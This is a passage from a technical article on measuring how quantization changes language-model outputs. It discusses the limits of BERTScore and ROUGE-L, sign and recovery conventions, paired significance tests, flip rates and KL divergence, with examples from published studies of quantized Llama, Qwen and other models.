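| Wrong word | 98.2% | 46.2% |
| Missing word | 97.0% | 46.3% |
| Wrong inflection | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Untranslated word | 100.0% | 72.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. In the second column, the flawed translation shares most of its wording with the reference, while the correct one uses different words. BERTScore often gives more credit for the shared wording than it takes away for the error. BLEU did even worse, with less than 13% in every category. Hanna and Bojar suggest that BERTScore may suit comparisons of very different systems better than comparisons of closely related ones. A quantized build and its baseline are very closely related, so BERTScore may be less suited to comparing them.

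In their third experiment, they left one to five grammatical errors in sentences written by learners of English. Even on the rescaled scale, these sentences scored on average only 0.9 to 1.9 points lower than the fully corrected versions, so these losses would all fall within a 2-point tolerance. A small penalty is partly reasonable because grammatical errors usually leave the meaning intact, but five errors in one sentence is a lot for a quality check to let through.

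#### Numbers, negation and noise

BERTScore is particularly poor at detecting wrong numbers. *FinNuE* (2025) tested it on financial sentences with altered figures and found an accuracy of 49%, which is no better than guessing. BERTScore treated 2% and 20% as nearly equivalent, partly because the tokenizer splits numbers into pieces and partly because greedy matching ignores the size of the number. FinBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial text, did no better than ordinary BERT. He and colleagues found the same weakness when they used a program to search for harmful edits that BERTScore wouldn't penalize. In one translation, changing "seven" to "eight" coworkers even raised the score by 0.28%. But they couldn't derive a general rule from such examples, because the same kind of edit lowered the score in other sentences.

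BERTScore passed He and colleagues' negation test, but the test only required the average score to fall, by any amount. The result is therefore compatible with a weakness that *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) warns about: scores of this type can penalise a reversed negation too lightly. The warning comes from research on turning brain recordings into text, where fixed outputs that ignored the recordings still earned respectable BERTScores because short, common phrases resemble almost any reference to some degree.

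How well BERTScore detects noise also depends on the embedding model. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) used BERTScore to separate valid outputs from deliberately corrupted ones, and with some embedding models it did no better than guessing. The pattern of errors suggested that BERTScore gives more weight to having the right tokens than to their order.

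BERTScore does not always penalize repetition. When He and colleagues appended up to 30 copies of a text's last four tokens, BERTScore penalized the change, but several scores based on the probability a language model assigns to the text did not. Yet Banterhearts reports that BERTScore rose by more than 8 points when AWQ or GPTQ quantized the smallest Llama 3.2 model, even though the output became more repetitive, and treats the gain as an artefact of degenerate text. The repetition test spoiled excellent text, whereas a small model's answers may match the references poorly to begin with, which leaves room for a worse answer to score higher. ROUGE-L rose by more than 25 points on the same builds, so the form of the answers must have changed considerably.

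### Changes that should not matter

BERTScore can also change for reasons unrelated to quality. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) looks for social bias by comparing pairs of candidates that differ only in a word for a social group. One reference is "The carpenter made a desk for the clerk because the clerk needed a desk". Nothing in it indicates the clerk's gender, so replacing the second "the clerk" with "she" or "he" should give the same score. The score was 70.14 with "she" and 38.87 with "he".

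These figures exaggerate the gap, because the study rescaled the scores so that the lowest in the test set became 0 and the highest 100. On that scale, the average difference over 396 such pairs was 0.21 points for ROUGE-1 and 6.99 for BERTScore with RoBERTa-large. With other embedding models, the BERTScore difference ranged from 3.75 to 8.73. It arises because BERT-like models learn stereotypes from their training text, which make "she" more similar to some occupations than to others. A version of BERT-large that Google had trained on text with the genders swapped cut the difference from 4.39 to 2.09 points, and its agreement with human ratings of translations hardly changed.

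If a quantized model switches from "she" to "he" in some of its answers, its BERTScore can change even though the answers are just as good. Averaging over many answers won't remove the effect if the switches are mostly in the same direction.

### Why long answers may be cut

BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens at a time, or somewhat under 400 English words. The BERTScore software cuts off any text beyond the embedding model's limit before computing the vectors. An 800-token answer therefore gets the same score whatever its last 290 or so tokens contain. If a quantized model writes well for 600 tokens and then repeats one sentence until it reaches its output limit, the repetition does not lower its BERTScore.

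BERTScore also truncates long references, so two long texts with similar openings can score highly even if they reach different conclusions. ROUGE-L has no such limit. Evaluators can split long texts into parts, but then they have to decide which parts to compare. They can also use an embedding model with a higher limit, but this changes the scale of the scores. They should at least record how many answers exceeded the limit.

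### Truth, instructions and refusals

BERTScore's main advantage over ROUGE-L is that it can give a high score to a good answer that is worded differently from the reference. It is much less reliable when a bad answer uses nearly the same words as the reference. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this as the main limitation of embedding scores, since tokens can be similar in meaning without conveying the same fact.

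BERTScore does not check whether the reference is correct. Suppose the reference is the baseline model's own answer, and it wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. A quantized build that repeats that answer gets a perfect score, while one that answers "Canberra" loses points.

*MENLI* (2022) addresses contradictions with a different kind of score, built from models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On translations altered to mislead automatic scores, its scores did roughly 30% to 50% better than the best standard score that needs no training on human ratings.

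BERTScore also can't measure whether an answer follows instructions, because its calculation doesn't include the user's request. If the user asks for one sentence and the model writes three, the extra words may lower the score, but they would lower it in the same way if the user had asked for three sentences and the reference happened to be short.

Refusals combine several of these problems. "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" differ only by the negation, and "refused" and "accepted" appear in such similar contexts that their vectors may also be close. A brief refusal and a long, sympathetic one can score poorly against each other although both decline the request. An evaluator therefore can't tell from an average BERTScore how many harmful requests a model refused, even if every prompt in the test was harmful.

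## How the change from the 16-bit baseline is computed

An evaluator can use ROUGE-L or BERTScore to compare a quantized model with its 16-bit baseline in two ways, and the same build can look very different depending on which one is used.

### Two ways to compare the models

One method needs reference answers, usually written by people. The evaluator scores both models against them and subtracts the baseline's average score from the quantized model's. Suppose there are N prompts. For prompt i, let rᵢ be the reference, bᵢ the baseline's answer and qᵢ the quantized model's answer, and let s(x, y) be the score of text x against text y. Then:

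delta = (1/N) × the sum over i of [s(qᵢ, rᵢ) − s(bᵢ, rᵢ)].

The other method uses the baseline's own answers as the references, so nobody has to write any:

similarity to the baseline = (1/N) × the sum over i of s(qᵢ, bᵢ).

If quantization changes nothing, the delta is 0 and the similarity is 1. The similarity doesn't measure how good either answer is, so a similarity of 0.56 is not a loss of 44 points.

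Suppose the reference answer to a question about a leak is "close the valve then call the engineer". The table gives the ROUGE-L of two answers.

| Answer | Against the reference | Against the baseline's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: "close the valve and wait outside" | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Quantized: "please call the engineer right away" | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Each answer shares three words in order with the reference, so the delta is 0. But the two answers share only the word "the", and a person who followed the second would leave the valve open.

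If the similarity is 1 on every prompt, the delta is 0, because the answers are the same. The delta can also be 0 when the similarity is below 1, as the example shows. A low similarity doesn't necessarily mean a loss of quality, since the quantized model may have used another good wording or even corrected a mistake. An answer with a high similarity can still contain a serious error, such as a wrong number.

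### Points, percentages and recovery

If ROUGE-L falls from 0.40 to 0.38, the delta is −0.02, or −2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The relative change is −0.02/0.40, or −5%, and the recovery is 0.38/0.40, or 95%. Someone who writes that the model "lost 2%" could mean 2 points or 2% of the baseline's score, which here is 0.8 points.

The difference between relative and absolute change matters most when the baseline's score is low. MLCommons requires 99% recovery for Llama 2 70B, which allows a loss of only about 0.29 points. A tolerance of 2 points would allow about seven times as much loss.

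Some researchers subtract in the opposite order. *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026) defines the change as the baseline's accuracy minus the quantized model's, so a positive number is a loss. It reports a change of 0.252 for a quantized copy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, whose accuracy on a commonsense test fell from 0.440 to 0.188. Under the sign convention used above, this change would be −25.2 points.

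That test has five options per question, so random guessing would score about 0.20. Ordinary recovery is 43%, which sounds as if the model had kept almost half of its ability, although it did no better than guessing. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by subtracting the chance score first:

retention = 100 × (quantized accuracy − chance) / (baseline accuracy − chance).

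The table applies both formulas to the GPT-OSS results of Hossain and colleagues.

| Test (options) | Baseline | Quantized | Recovery | Retention above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla MMLU (4) | 36.9% | 23.3% | 63% | −14% |
| CommonsenseQA-BN (5) | 44.0% | 18.8% | 43% | −5% |
| OpenBookQA-BN (4) | 58.4% | 26.8% | 46% | 5% |
| PIQA-BN (2) | 64.1% | 49.7% | 78% | −2% |
| BoolQ-BN (2) | 53.9% | 50.9% | 94% | 23% |

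The quantized GPT-OSS scored close to chance on all five tests. Hossain and colleagues say it still performed reasonably only on BoolQ-BN, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. But the baseline scored barely above chance on that test, so its score could fall only slightly before reaching chance.

Rounding to 8 bits probably isn't the main cause of the collapse that Hossain and colleagues reported. The name of the quantized file includes "ShiningValiant3", which suggests somebody had trained the model further before quantizing it. They also loaded the baseline in Transformers but the quantized file in llama.cpp. Their 8-bit copies of Qwen and Llama never lost more than 2.5 points.

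Zhou and colleagues applied their formula to 76 quantized builds and 11 tests. They averaged the results within each of three task types (common sense, knowledge and reasoning) and gave each type equal weight. The table shows the overall retention, in percent, of Qwen3 models quantized with GPTQ.

| Bits | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
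| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

A 4-bit model can be nearly intact or have lost more than a quarter of its ability, depending on its size. The quantization method matters too. At 3 bits, Llama-3-8B retained 39.3% with plain rounding, 67.5% with GPTQ and 73.4% with AWQ. The GPTQ figure is an average of 84.7% on common sense, 57.9% on knowledge and 59.8% on reasoning.

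Subtracting chance makes recovery percentages unstable when the baseline barely beats guessing. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, report that an 8-bit build of Llama 3.1 8B recovered 156% of the baseline's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. After the subtraction, the baseline scored 3.7 out of 100 and the 8-bit build scored 5.7. They therefore looked for the lowest recoveries only among tests on which the baseline scored above 40.

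BERTScore has a similar problem because of its floor. If the score falls from 0.92 to 0.90, recovery is 98% on the raw scale, but only 78% after subtracting a floor of 0.83 from both scores.

### How closely quantized Llama models follow the baseline

Kurtić and colleagues, most of them at Red Hat, also made the best-known comparison of text from quantized models with text from the baseline. They tested the chat versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters in three formats: 8-bit floating-point weights and activations, 8-bit integer weights and activations, and 4-bit weights (made with GPTQ) with 16-bit activations.

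The prompts came from Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. All the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling one at random. The researchers compared each quantized model's answers with those of the 16-bit model of the same size, using ROUGE, BERTScore and a sentence-similarity score that, like SemScore, compares one vector per text. The table gives each score averaged over the three formats.

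| Score against the 16-bit model's answers | 8B | 70B and 405B |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Kurtić and colleagues conclude that the large models keep most of the baseline's word choices and structure, that the 8B model varies more but preserves the meaning, and that quality is high in every format.

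Their conclusion about wording seems generous. When two answers have the same length, a ROUGE-L of 0.46 means that they share fewer than half of their words in order. The BERTScores look much better, but they come from RoBERTa-large, which has a floor of about 0.83. If the scores are raw, 0.92 is only a little more than halfway from that floor to a perfect match. Answers to difficult requests also often exceed the model's 512-token limit.

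Many of the quantized models' answers differed from the baseline's, but they were about as good. On the same 500 prompts, a judge model compared the answers of the baseline and the quantized models with those of another model, and the quantized models' win rates were between 2.8 points below and 1.4 points above the baseline's. On an older collection of standard tests, average recovery ranged from 98.7% to 100.3%.

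Greedy decoding probably exaggerates the difference in wording. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer is then generated from different text. ROUGE-L therefore depends partly on how early the first such change happens.

### What has to stay the same

A comparison only measures quantization if nothing else differs between the two runs. At a minimum, the evaluator should keep the following constant.

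- The trained model. A quantized copy of a fine-tuned model needs the fine-tuned model as its baseline.
- The prompt template, which is the fixed wording and formatting around each question. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, tried three templates on MMLU and found that accuracy varied by 2 to 10 points, while the largest change from 4-bit quantization in their study was 3.2 points. They used only 50 questions per template, so 2 points is a single question. In *We ran over half a million evaluations on quantized LLMs* (2024), an article for Red Hat, Kurtić's team also names chat formatting as a likely source of complaints about quantized models.
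- The runtime. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, saw a 4-bit build of Llama 3.3 70B score 17.7% in vLLM, a runtime for servers, compared with 57.2% for the baseline. They suspect a bug, because the loss was much less severe when they spot-checked the same build in Transformers. Kadadekar's comparison has a runtime mismatch too.
- The decoding method. Kübler and colleagues reran unquantized Llama 3.1 8B with a little randomness (a temperature of 0.3), and about 20% of its answers to a version of MMLU changed between right and wrong. Quantizing the model to 4 bits had nearly the same effect.
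- The length cap, because answer length affects ROUGE-L. The evaluator should also count how many answers reach the cap, since a rambling model reaches it more often.
- The scorer, including its version, tokenizer, embedding model and rescaling.

### Comparing the baseline with itself

Sometimes the 16-bit model doesn't fit on the available hardware, so an 8-bit build serves as the baseline. The delta then leaves out any change in score between 16 and 8 bits. If the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit models score 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38, the 4-bit model's delta is −0.02 against the 16-bit model but −0.01 against the 8-bit build.

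If a change in score was measured from an 8-bit model, a later measurement of the 16-bit model can supply the missing part, because score differences add up. Similarity scores can't be combined this way, because an answer can differ from the 8-bit model's answer in one place and from the 16-bit model's in another. To measure similarity to the 16-bit model's answers, the evaluator has to generate them.

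An 8-bit build is a better substitute for the original model when only the average score matters than when individual answers matter. Zhou and colleagues' 8-bit Qwen3 builds kept their full average accuracy, but Kübler and colleagues found that the answers of 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B builds changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 4.5% to 8.7% of questions.

Even an unquantized model doesn't always give the same answers when it is run again. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of operations can change with the hardware, the runtime or the other requests on the server. Kübler and colleagues measured the effect by rerunning the same 16-bit Llama model on a test suite of 25,282 questions in several ways that should have made no difference.

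| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Flips | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same command, run again | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.4% | +0.01 |
| Older type of GPU | 2.7% | +0.14 |
| Transformers instead of vLLM | 2.8% | +0.08 |
| 8-bit weights | 4.5% | −0.11 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 |

A flip is a question that one model answers correctly and the other does not. Without the first four rows, a reader might blame quantization for all of the 4.5% in the fifth. In the plain rerun, 328 of the 331 flips were on a mathematics test that requires a written-out solution, and four of the other five tests had none. Long generated answers evidently vary much more than short choices, so a comparison of texts needs such a control even more than a multiple-choice test does.

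Kurtić and colleagues don't report similarity scores between two sets of answers from the 16-bit model, produced on different GPUs. If those sets had a ROUGE-L of 0.60 against each other, a score of 0.56 for the quantized models would be unremarkable, while a baseline of 0.95 would mean that quantization caused most of the change in wording. Their win rates come from two runs, and the unquantized 70B model got 55.8% in one and 58.2% in the other. That 2.4-point gap is almost as large as the biggest change they found for any quantized build.

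### Telling a loss from chance

Suppose the 16-bit baseline and the quantized model are given the same 500 questions. The baseline answers 350 correctly (70%) and the quantized model answers 340 correctly (68%), so the change is −2 percentage points.

| | Quantized right | Quantized wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | 320 | 30 |
| **Baseline wrong** | 20 | 130 |

McNemar's test uses only the 50 questions on which the models disagree. The quantized build lost 30 of these and won 20. If the models were equally accurate, each question would be equally likely to favour either one, and the probability of the quantized build losing 30 or more would be about 0.10. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evaluator can't rule out chance.

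A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of the delta. It draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps both models' results for each one. It then computes the delta, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the deltas. Here that range would be about −4.8 to +0.8 points.

Pairing the two models' results on each question makes the test much more sensitive. Both models tend to get the same hard questions wrong, so most of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out. In this example, the standard error of the delta is 1.4 points, but it would be 2.9 points if the two accuracies were treated as independent. For the same reason, overlapping confidence intervals, which Kurtić and colleagues cite for their win rates, are weak evidence that two models are equally good.

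#### How small a loss a test can detect

Before running a test, an evaluator can work out what it is able to detect. Zhuang and colleagues give a formula that, with the usual settings, becomes

detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(d/m),

where m is the number of questions and d is the share on which the models disagree. The 2.8 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 0.05 level that detects a real change 80% of the time. With 500 questions and 10% disagreement, the result is 4.0 points. The evaluator in the example would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting a real loss of 2 points, and would have needed almost 2,000 questions to raise it to 80%. The same arithmetic applies to refusals: with 100 harmful requests and 10% disagreement, the smallest reliably detectable change is 8.9 points.

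Zhuang and colleagues compared four models with their 4-bit copies on four tests of 500 questions each. All 16 deltas were below 4.0 points, so none of them shows a loss, but the tests could easily have missed losses of 2 or 3 points. They assumed the 10% because they hadn't saved the results for individual questions. The assumption was reasonable, since Kübler and colleagues measured 12.6% and 10.6% for two working 4-bit builds.

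Large tests can detect much smaller changes. Kübler and colleagues found that storing Llama 3.1 8B's intermediate record of the text in 8 bits lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points. The model got 1,241 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 1,042 right that it had previously missed. The probability of such a result by chance was below 0.0001. The evidence was even clearer for the 4-bit build, which lost 1.73 points, yet both losses fall within a tolerance of 2 points.

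#### Showing that two models are equivalent

Failing to detect a loss doesn't show that there is none. To show that a build is good enough, the evaluator has to choose the largest acceptable loss before seeing the results, then check that the confidence interval for the change excludes any larger loss. This is a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test also sets a limit on gains, which is useful when any change in behaviour would be a concern.

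The build in the example fails a 2-point limit because its interval extends to −4.8, though it hasn't been shown to be either worse than the baseline or equivalent to it. A model can be measurably worse and still pass. For Llama 3.3 70B, Kübler and colleagues measured a loss of 0.29 points from the same 8-bit storage, with a standard error of 0.14. The interval runs from roughly −0.6 to just below 0, so the loss is probably real but well within the 2-point limit.

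Many studies use a tolerance without such a test. *GHOST-Q* (2026), which examines quantized models that process images, allows a change of 2 points on one of its tests but describes this as only a reporting convention. It also corrects for the number of comparisons. Without this correction, one or two of 36 comparisons at the 0.05 level would look significant on average even if quantization had changed nothing.

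McNemar's test requires each answer to be marked right or wrong. ROUGE-L and BERTScore give each answer a numerical score, so they need a paired bootstrap or a permutation test. A permutation test randomly swaps the two models' scores on some of the prompts, recomputes the delta, and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed delta. Kübler and colleagues advise against converting the scores to pass or fail to use McNemar's test, because this discards information.

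### A case in which translation held up and emotion recognition did not

Geng, Ji and Xu (2026), in *Text Scores Do Not Establish Performance on Lexically Non-Diagnostic Speech Tasks*, applied these methods to Qwen2-Audio, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes recorded speech as input. They made two builds, averaging 6 and 7 bits per weight, by storing some parts of the model in 4 bits and others in 8. They chose both based on translation scores on a separate set of recordings.

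In the first test, the model translated 508 English recordings into German, and each translation was scored with BLEU against one reference. In the second, the model had to name the emotion in 512 recordings of 16 actors speaking the same two sentences with eight different emotions. Each sentence occurs equally often with every emotion, so guessing from even a perfect transcript would be right only 12.5% of the time.

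| | 16-bit | 6-bit | 7-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 20.36 | 20.22 | 20.33 |
| Change (95% interval) | | −0.15 (−0.51 to +0.14) | −0.04 (−0.38 to +0.26) |
| Emotion accuracy | 70.12% | 66.41% | 68.95% |
| Change in points (95% interval) | | −3.71 (−6.05 to −1.37) | −1.17 (−2.73 to +0.20) |

The 6-bit build's BLEU hardly changed, and the interval for the change includes zero. But the build named only 340 emotions correctly, compared with the baseline's 359, a drop that checking the translations alone would have given no reason to suspect.

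Geng and colleagues don't claim that translation quality was preserved, because they hadn't set an acceptable loss in advance. If they had set it at 0.5 BLEU, the 6-bit build would have narrowly failed, because its interval extends to −0.51.

They also kept each actor's 32 recordings together when they resampled the emotion results. An actor whose emotions are hard to recognize affects all 32, so treating the recordings as 512 independent items would make the interval too narrow. As a second check, they reversed the sign of the accuracy change for every possible combination of the 16 actors. If quantization had made no difference, a change at least as large as the observed one would occur in 1.5% of the 65,536 combinations. Accuracy fell for 12 actors, rose for two and stayed the same for two.

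The evidence for the loss is good but not overwhelming. Geng and colleagues made six comparisons on the emotion test without correcting for the number of comparisons, and a strict correction would raise the 1.5% to about 9%. They also tested other mixtures of 4-bit and 8-bit parts with the same average sizes. One of the 7-bit mixtures reached 73.44%, 3.3 points above the unquantized model. That gain is about as large as the loss in the 6-bit build, so the outcome may depend heavily on which parts of the model lose precision.

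## What an unchanged average conceals

In the speech example, the translation score barely changed even though performance fell on another task. An average can also hide changes on the questions it covers. If a quantized model misses twelve questions that its baseline answered correctly, but correctly answers twelve that its baseline missed, its accuracy stays the same.

### Counting flips

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the flip rate, which counts answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the rates on multiple-choice tests by roughly 20% to 40%.

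The researchers quantized Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters in six ways and ran them on seven standard tests. Accuracy usually stayed within 1% of the baseline's, but many individual answers changed. The table gives some of the results, including those on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

| Model and test | Quantization | Accuracy change (points) | Flips |
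|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, MMLU | GPTQ, 8-bit | −0.01 | 0.26% |
| Llama 2 70B, MMLU | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.76 | 4.05% |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.14 | 6.49% |
| Llama 2 13B, ARC-Challenge | AWQ, 4-bit | 0.00 | 6.31% |
| Llama 2 7B, PIQA | bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 0.00 | 6.09% |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −2.36 | 13.62% |

The last row has the highest flip rate in the main comparison, but its accuracy also fell noticeably. The fourth and fifth rows are better examples of a hidden change, because their accuracy stayed the same while about 6% of the answers flipped.

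Flips were more common on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written solution. An 8-bit copy of Cohere's Command R+ solved 69.5% of them, the same share as the original, yet 12.4% of the answers flipped. Rounding may not have caused all of these flips, since Kübler and colleagues found that long solutions vary even when the same model runs twice.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same general pattern for copies quantized to between 8 and 2 bits. Their behaviour usually shifted even where accuracy and perplexity changed little.

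### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

Changes from right to wrong should far outnumber changes from wrong to right. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right.

Dutta and colleagues explain the near balance by the model's confidence, measured as the gap between the probabilities of its first and second choices. A small disturbance can swap the two only if the gap is narrow, and narrow gaps are more common when the model is wrong. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average gap was 0.76 on questions it answered correctly and 0.43 on the others.

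Out of every 1,000 questions, the baseline version of this model got about 632 right and 368 wrong. Quantizing it to 4 bits with AWQ changed 3.8% of the right answers, or 24, and 9.5% of the wrong answers, or 35. About 16 of those 35 became right, so the net loss was only 8 questions in 1,000, although 59 answers changed. Random switching would have corrected a third of the changed wrong answers. Almost half became right, presumably because the model's second choice is often correct.

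Gains and losses can cancel this way only if the baseline has enough wrong answers for the quantized model to correct. A baseline that scores 98 out of 100, whether on trivia or on refusing harmful requests, has very few, so nearly all flips must be losses.

### Volume and direction

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, split the change in a score into the number of flips and the share of them that are improvements. Suppose a test has N items, and the quantized model gains g correct answers and loses l. Its score changes by (g − l)/N. Let the volume be V = g + l and let f = g/V be the share of flips that are gains. Then g = fV and l = (1 − f)V, so g − l = V(2f − 1), and

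quantized score = baseline score + V(2f − 1)/N.

With 12 gains and 12 losses on 200 questions, V is 24 and f is 0.5. The delta is zero, but 12% of the answers flipped. The table compares this case with three others.

| Gains | Losses | f | Accuracy change (points) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0.50 | 0 | 12% |
| 6 | 18 | 0.25 | −6 | 12% |
| 18 | 6 | 0.75 | +6 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1% |

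An evaluator needs both accuracy and the flip rate, because accuracy doesn't distinguish the first row from the last and the flip rate doesn't distinguish among the first three rows.

The formula is exact only if every item is scored as right or wrong and all items count equally. Changes in individual answers' ROUGE-L and BERTScore scores can cancel out in the average in much the same way, but the size of the change varies from answer to answer.

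A delta of zero is also less certain when many answers flip. By Zhuang and colleagues' formula, a 200-question test with 12% disagreement can reliably detect a real change only if it is about 6.9 points or larger.

### What KL divergence adds

Flips only register a change that turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, also registers smaller shifts. At each position in a text, the baseline assigns a probability p(i) to every possible next token i, and the quantized model assigns q(i). The divergence at that position is

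KL(p‖q) = the sum over i of p(i) × ln(p(i)/q(i)).

KL divergence is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart, with most weight on the tokens to which the baseline assigns high probability. Evaluators usually report its average over all positions. Both models process the same fixed text, so nobody has to grade answers. *Shifter Quantization* (2026) describes the standard comparison in llama.cpp, which reports KL divergence, perplexity and the share of positions at which both models have the same most likely token.

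Perplexity can stay the same even when quantization changes a model's predictions. If the baseline gives two successive tokens of the text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and the quantized model gives them 0.2 and 0.5, both models have a perplexity of 3.16 on those tokens. The KL divergence between the models isn't zero, because it compares their predictions at each position.

A related measure, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one set into the other. Here are two examples with a vocabulary of three tokens.

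| Baseline | Quantized | KL divergence | Total variation | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.023 | 0.10 | Unchanged |
| 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | 0.44, 0.46, 0.10 | 0.0009 | 0.02 | Changed |

The larger shift doesn't change the model's most likely token, but the tiny one does, so neither measure can show from a single position whether that token changed. Averages over many positions are much more informative.

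#### From divergence to changed tokens

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) compared 802 altered copies of 19 open models with their originals. The alterations included quantization, the removal of weights or whole layers, and random noise. A "flip" in this study is a change in the most likely next token, whether or not any answer became right or wrong.

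The share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence was harder to interpret because changed tokens rise roughly with its square root, so cutting KL to a quarter only halves them. A small disturbance moves the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to the disturbance's size, but KL grows with the square of that size. Gemma 3 models that Google trained with 4-bit rounding had 29% to 57% of the KL of ordinary 4-bit copies, but still 55% to 77% of the changed tokens.

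The conversion also depends on the text. Almeida Felicio looked at pairs of copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. When both copies came from the same model and were tested on the same text, KL ranked only 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order. When the models and texts differed, KL ranked 10.8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.3% for total variation. Comparing KL values from different publications is therefore risky.

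Chen and colleagues provide an example. They rounded Qwen3-32B to NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format from NVIDIA, without using any sample text.

| Text | KL divergence | Most likely token changed |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 0.045 | 10.7% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.079 | 8.3% |
| WikiText | 0.090 | 12.7% |

The mathematics text has a higher KL divergence than the web pages but fewer changed tokens. Most tokens in mathematical solutions are nearly certain, so a few uncertain positions account for much of the divergence.

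The same model's accuracy fell by an average of only 0.43 points over six tests. This is consistent with the table, because a different next token may be a synonym or a harmless change of phrasing. But nearly all of the loss came from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify the noun a pronoun refers to. Accuracy on WinoGrande dropped from 72.85% to 70.48%, while the changes on the other five tests ranged from −0.43 to +0.37 points. The WinoGrande drop may be partly chance, because each score has an uncertainty of about 1.3 points.

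#### A large divergence with few flips, and no flips at all

Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, report a much larger contrast from 120 runs with five models. Teuken-7B, a model for European languages, scored 68.9% on PIQA at 16 bits and 68.7% in the simple 4-bit format Q4_0. Only 4.84% of the answers flipped, but the total variation was 0.56. In the more elaborate Q4_K format, accuracy was 69.2% and total variation was 0.136.

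Qamar and colleagues computed the 0.56 over the whole vocabulary at the first token after the prompt, whereas the test compares only the probabilities of the listed answers. Much of the shift could therefore involve tokens that don't affect the choice, so the 0.56 does not mean that more than half of the answers changed.

The same study shows why a flip rate of zero can mislead. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B answered "True" to every question, at 16 bits and at every quantization level down to 2 bits. No answers flipped because they didn't depend on the questions, and accuracy stayed at 62.2%, the share of questions whose answer is "True".

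### Choosing between builds by KL divergence

People who quantize models often use KL divergence to pick the best build, since it takes much less compute than running a set of benchmarks. *G²PTQ* (2026), for instance, calls it a reliable proxy for overall degradation. Nikolić and colleagues tested this on public GGUF builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model, and Devstral-Small-2-24B, a programming model from Mistral.

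For each build, they measured KL on WikiText and averaged the scores on tests of programming, mathematics, tool use and instruction following. The table gives rank correlations, where −1 would mean that a build with a higher KL always ranks lower on the other quantity.

| | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All builds | 28 | 41 |
| KL and benchmark score | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Near-baseline builds | 17 | 16 |
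| KL and benchmark score | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| KL and volume of flips | +0.94 | +0.55 |
| KL and share of flips that are gains | −0.14 | −0.41 |

Across all the builds, a high KL was a good predictor of a low score, mainly because of the heavily damaged builds. The smallest Devstral build, at 1.88 bits per weight, scored 0.089, while the near-baseline builds scored around 0.70. Among the builds a user would seriously consider, KL still tracked how many answers flipped but was a poor predictor of whether the flips were improvements.

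Nikolić and colleagues also tested whether KL could predict which build would solve an individual programming problem. They paired one Qwen build with each of five others and took the problems that exactly one of the two solved. The build with the lower KL on a problem solved it in only 42% to 49% of cases, slightly worse than chance.

#### How strong the evidence is

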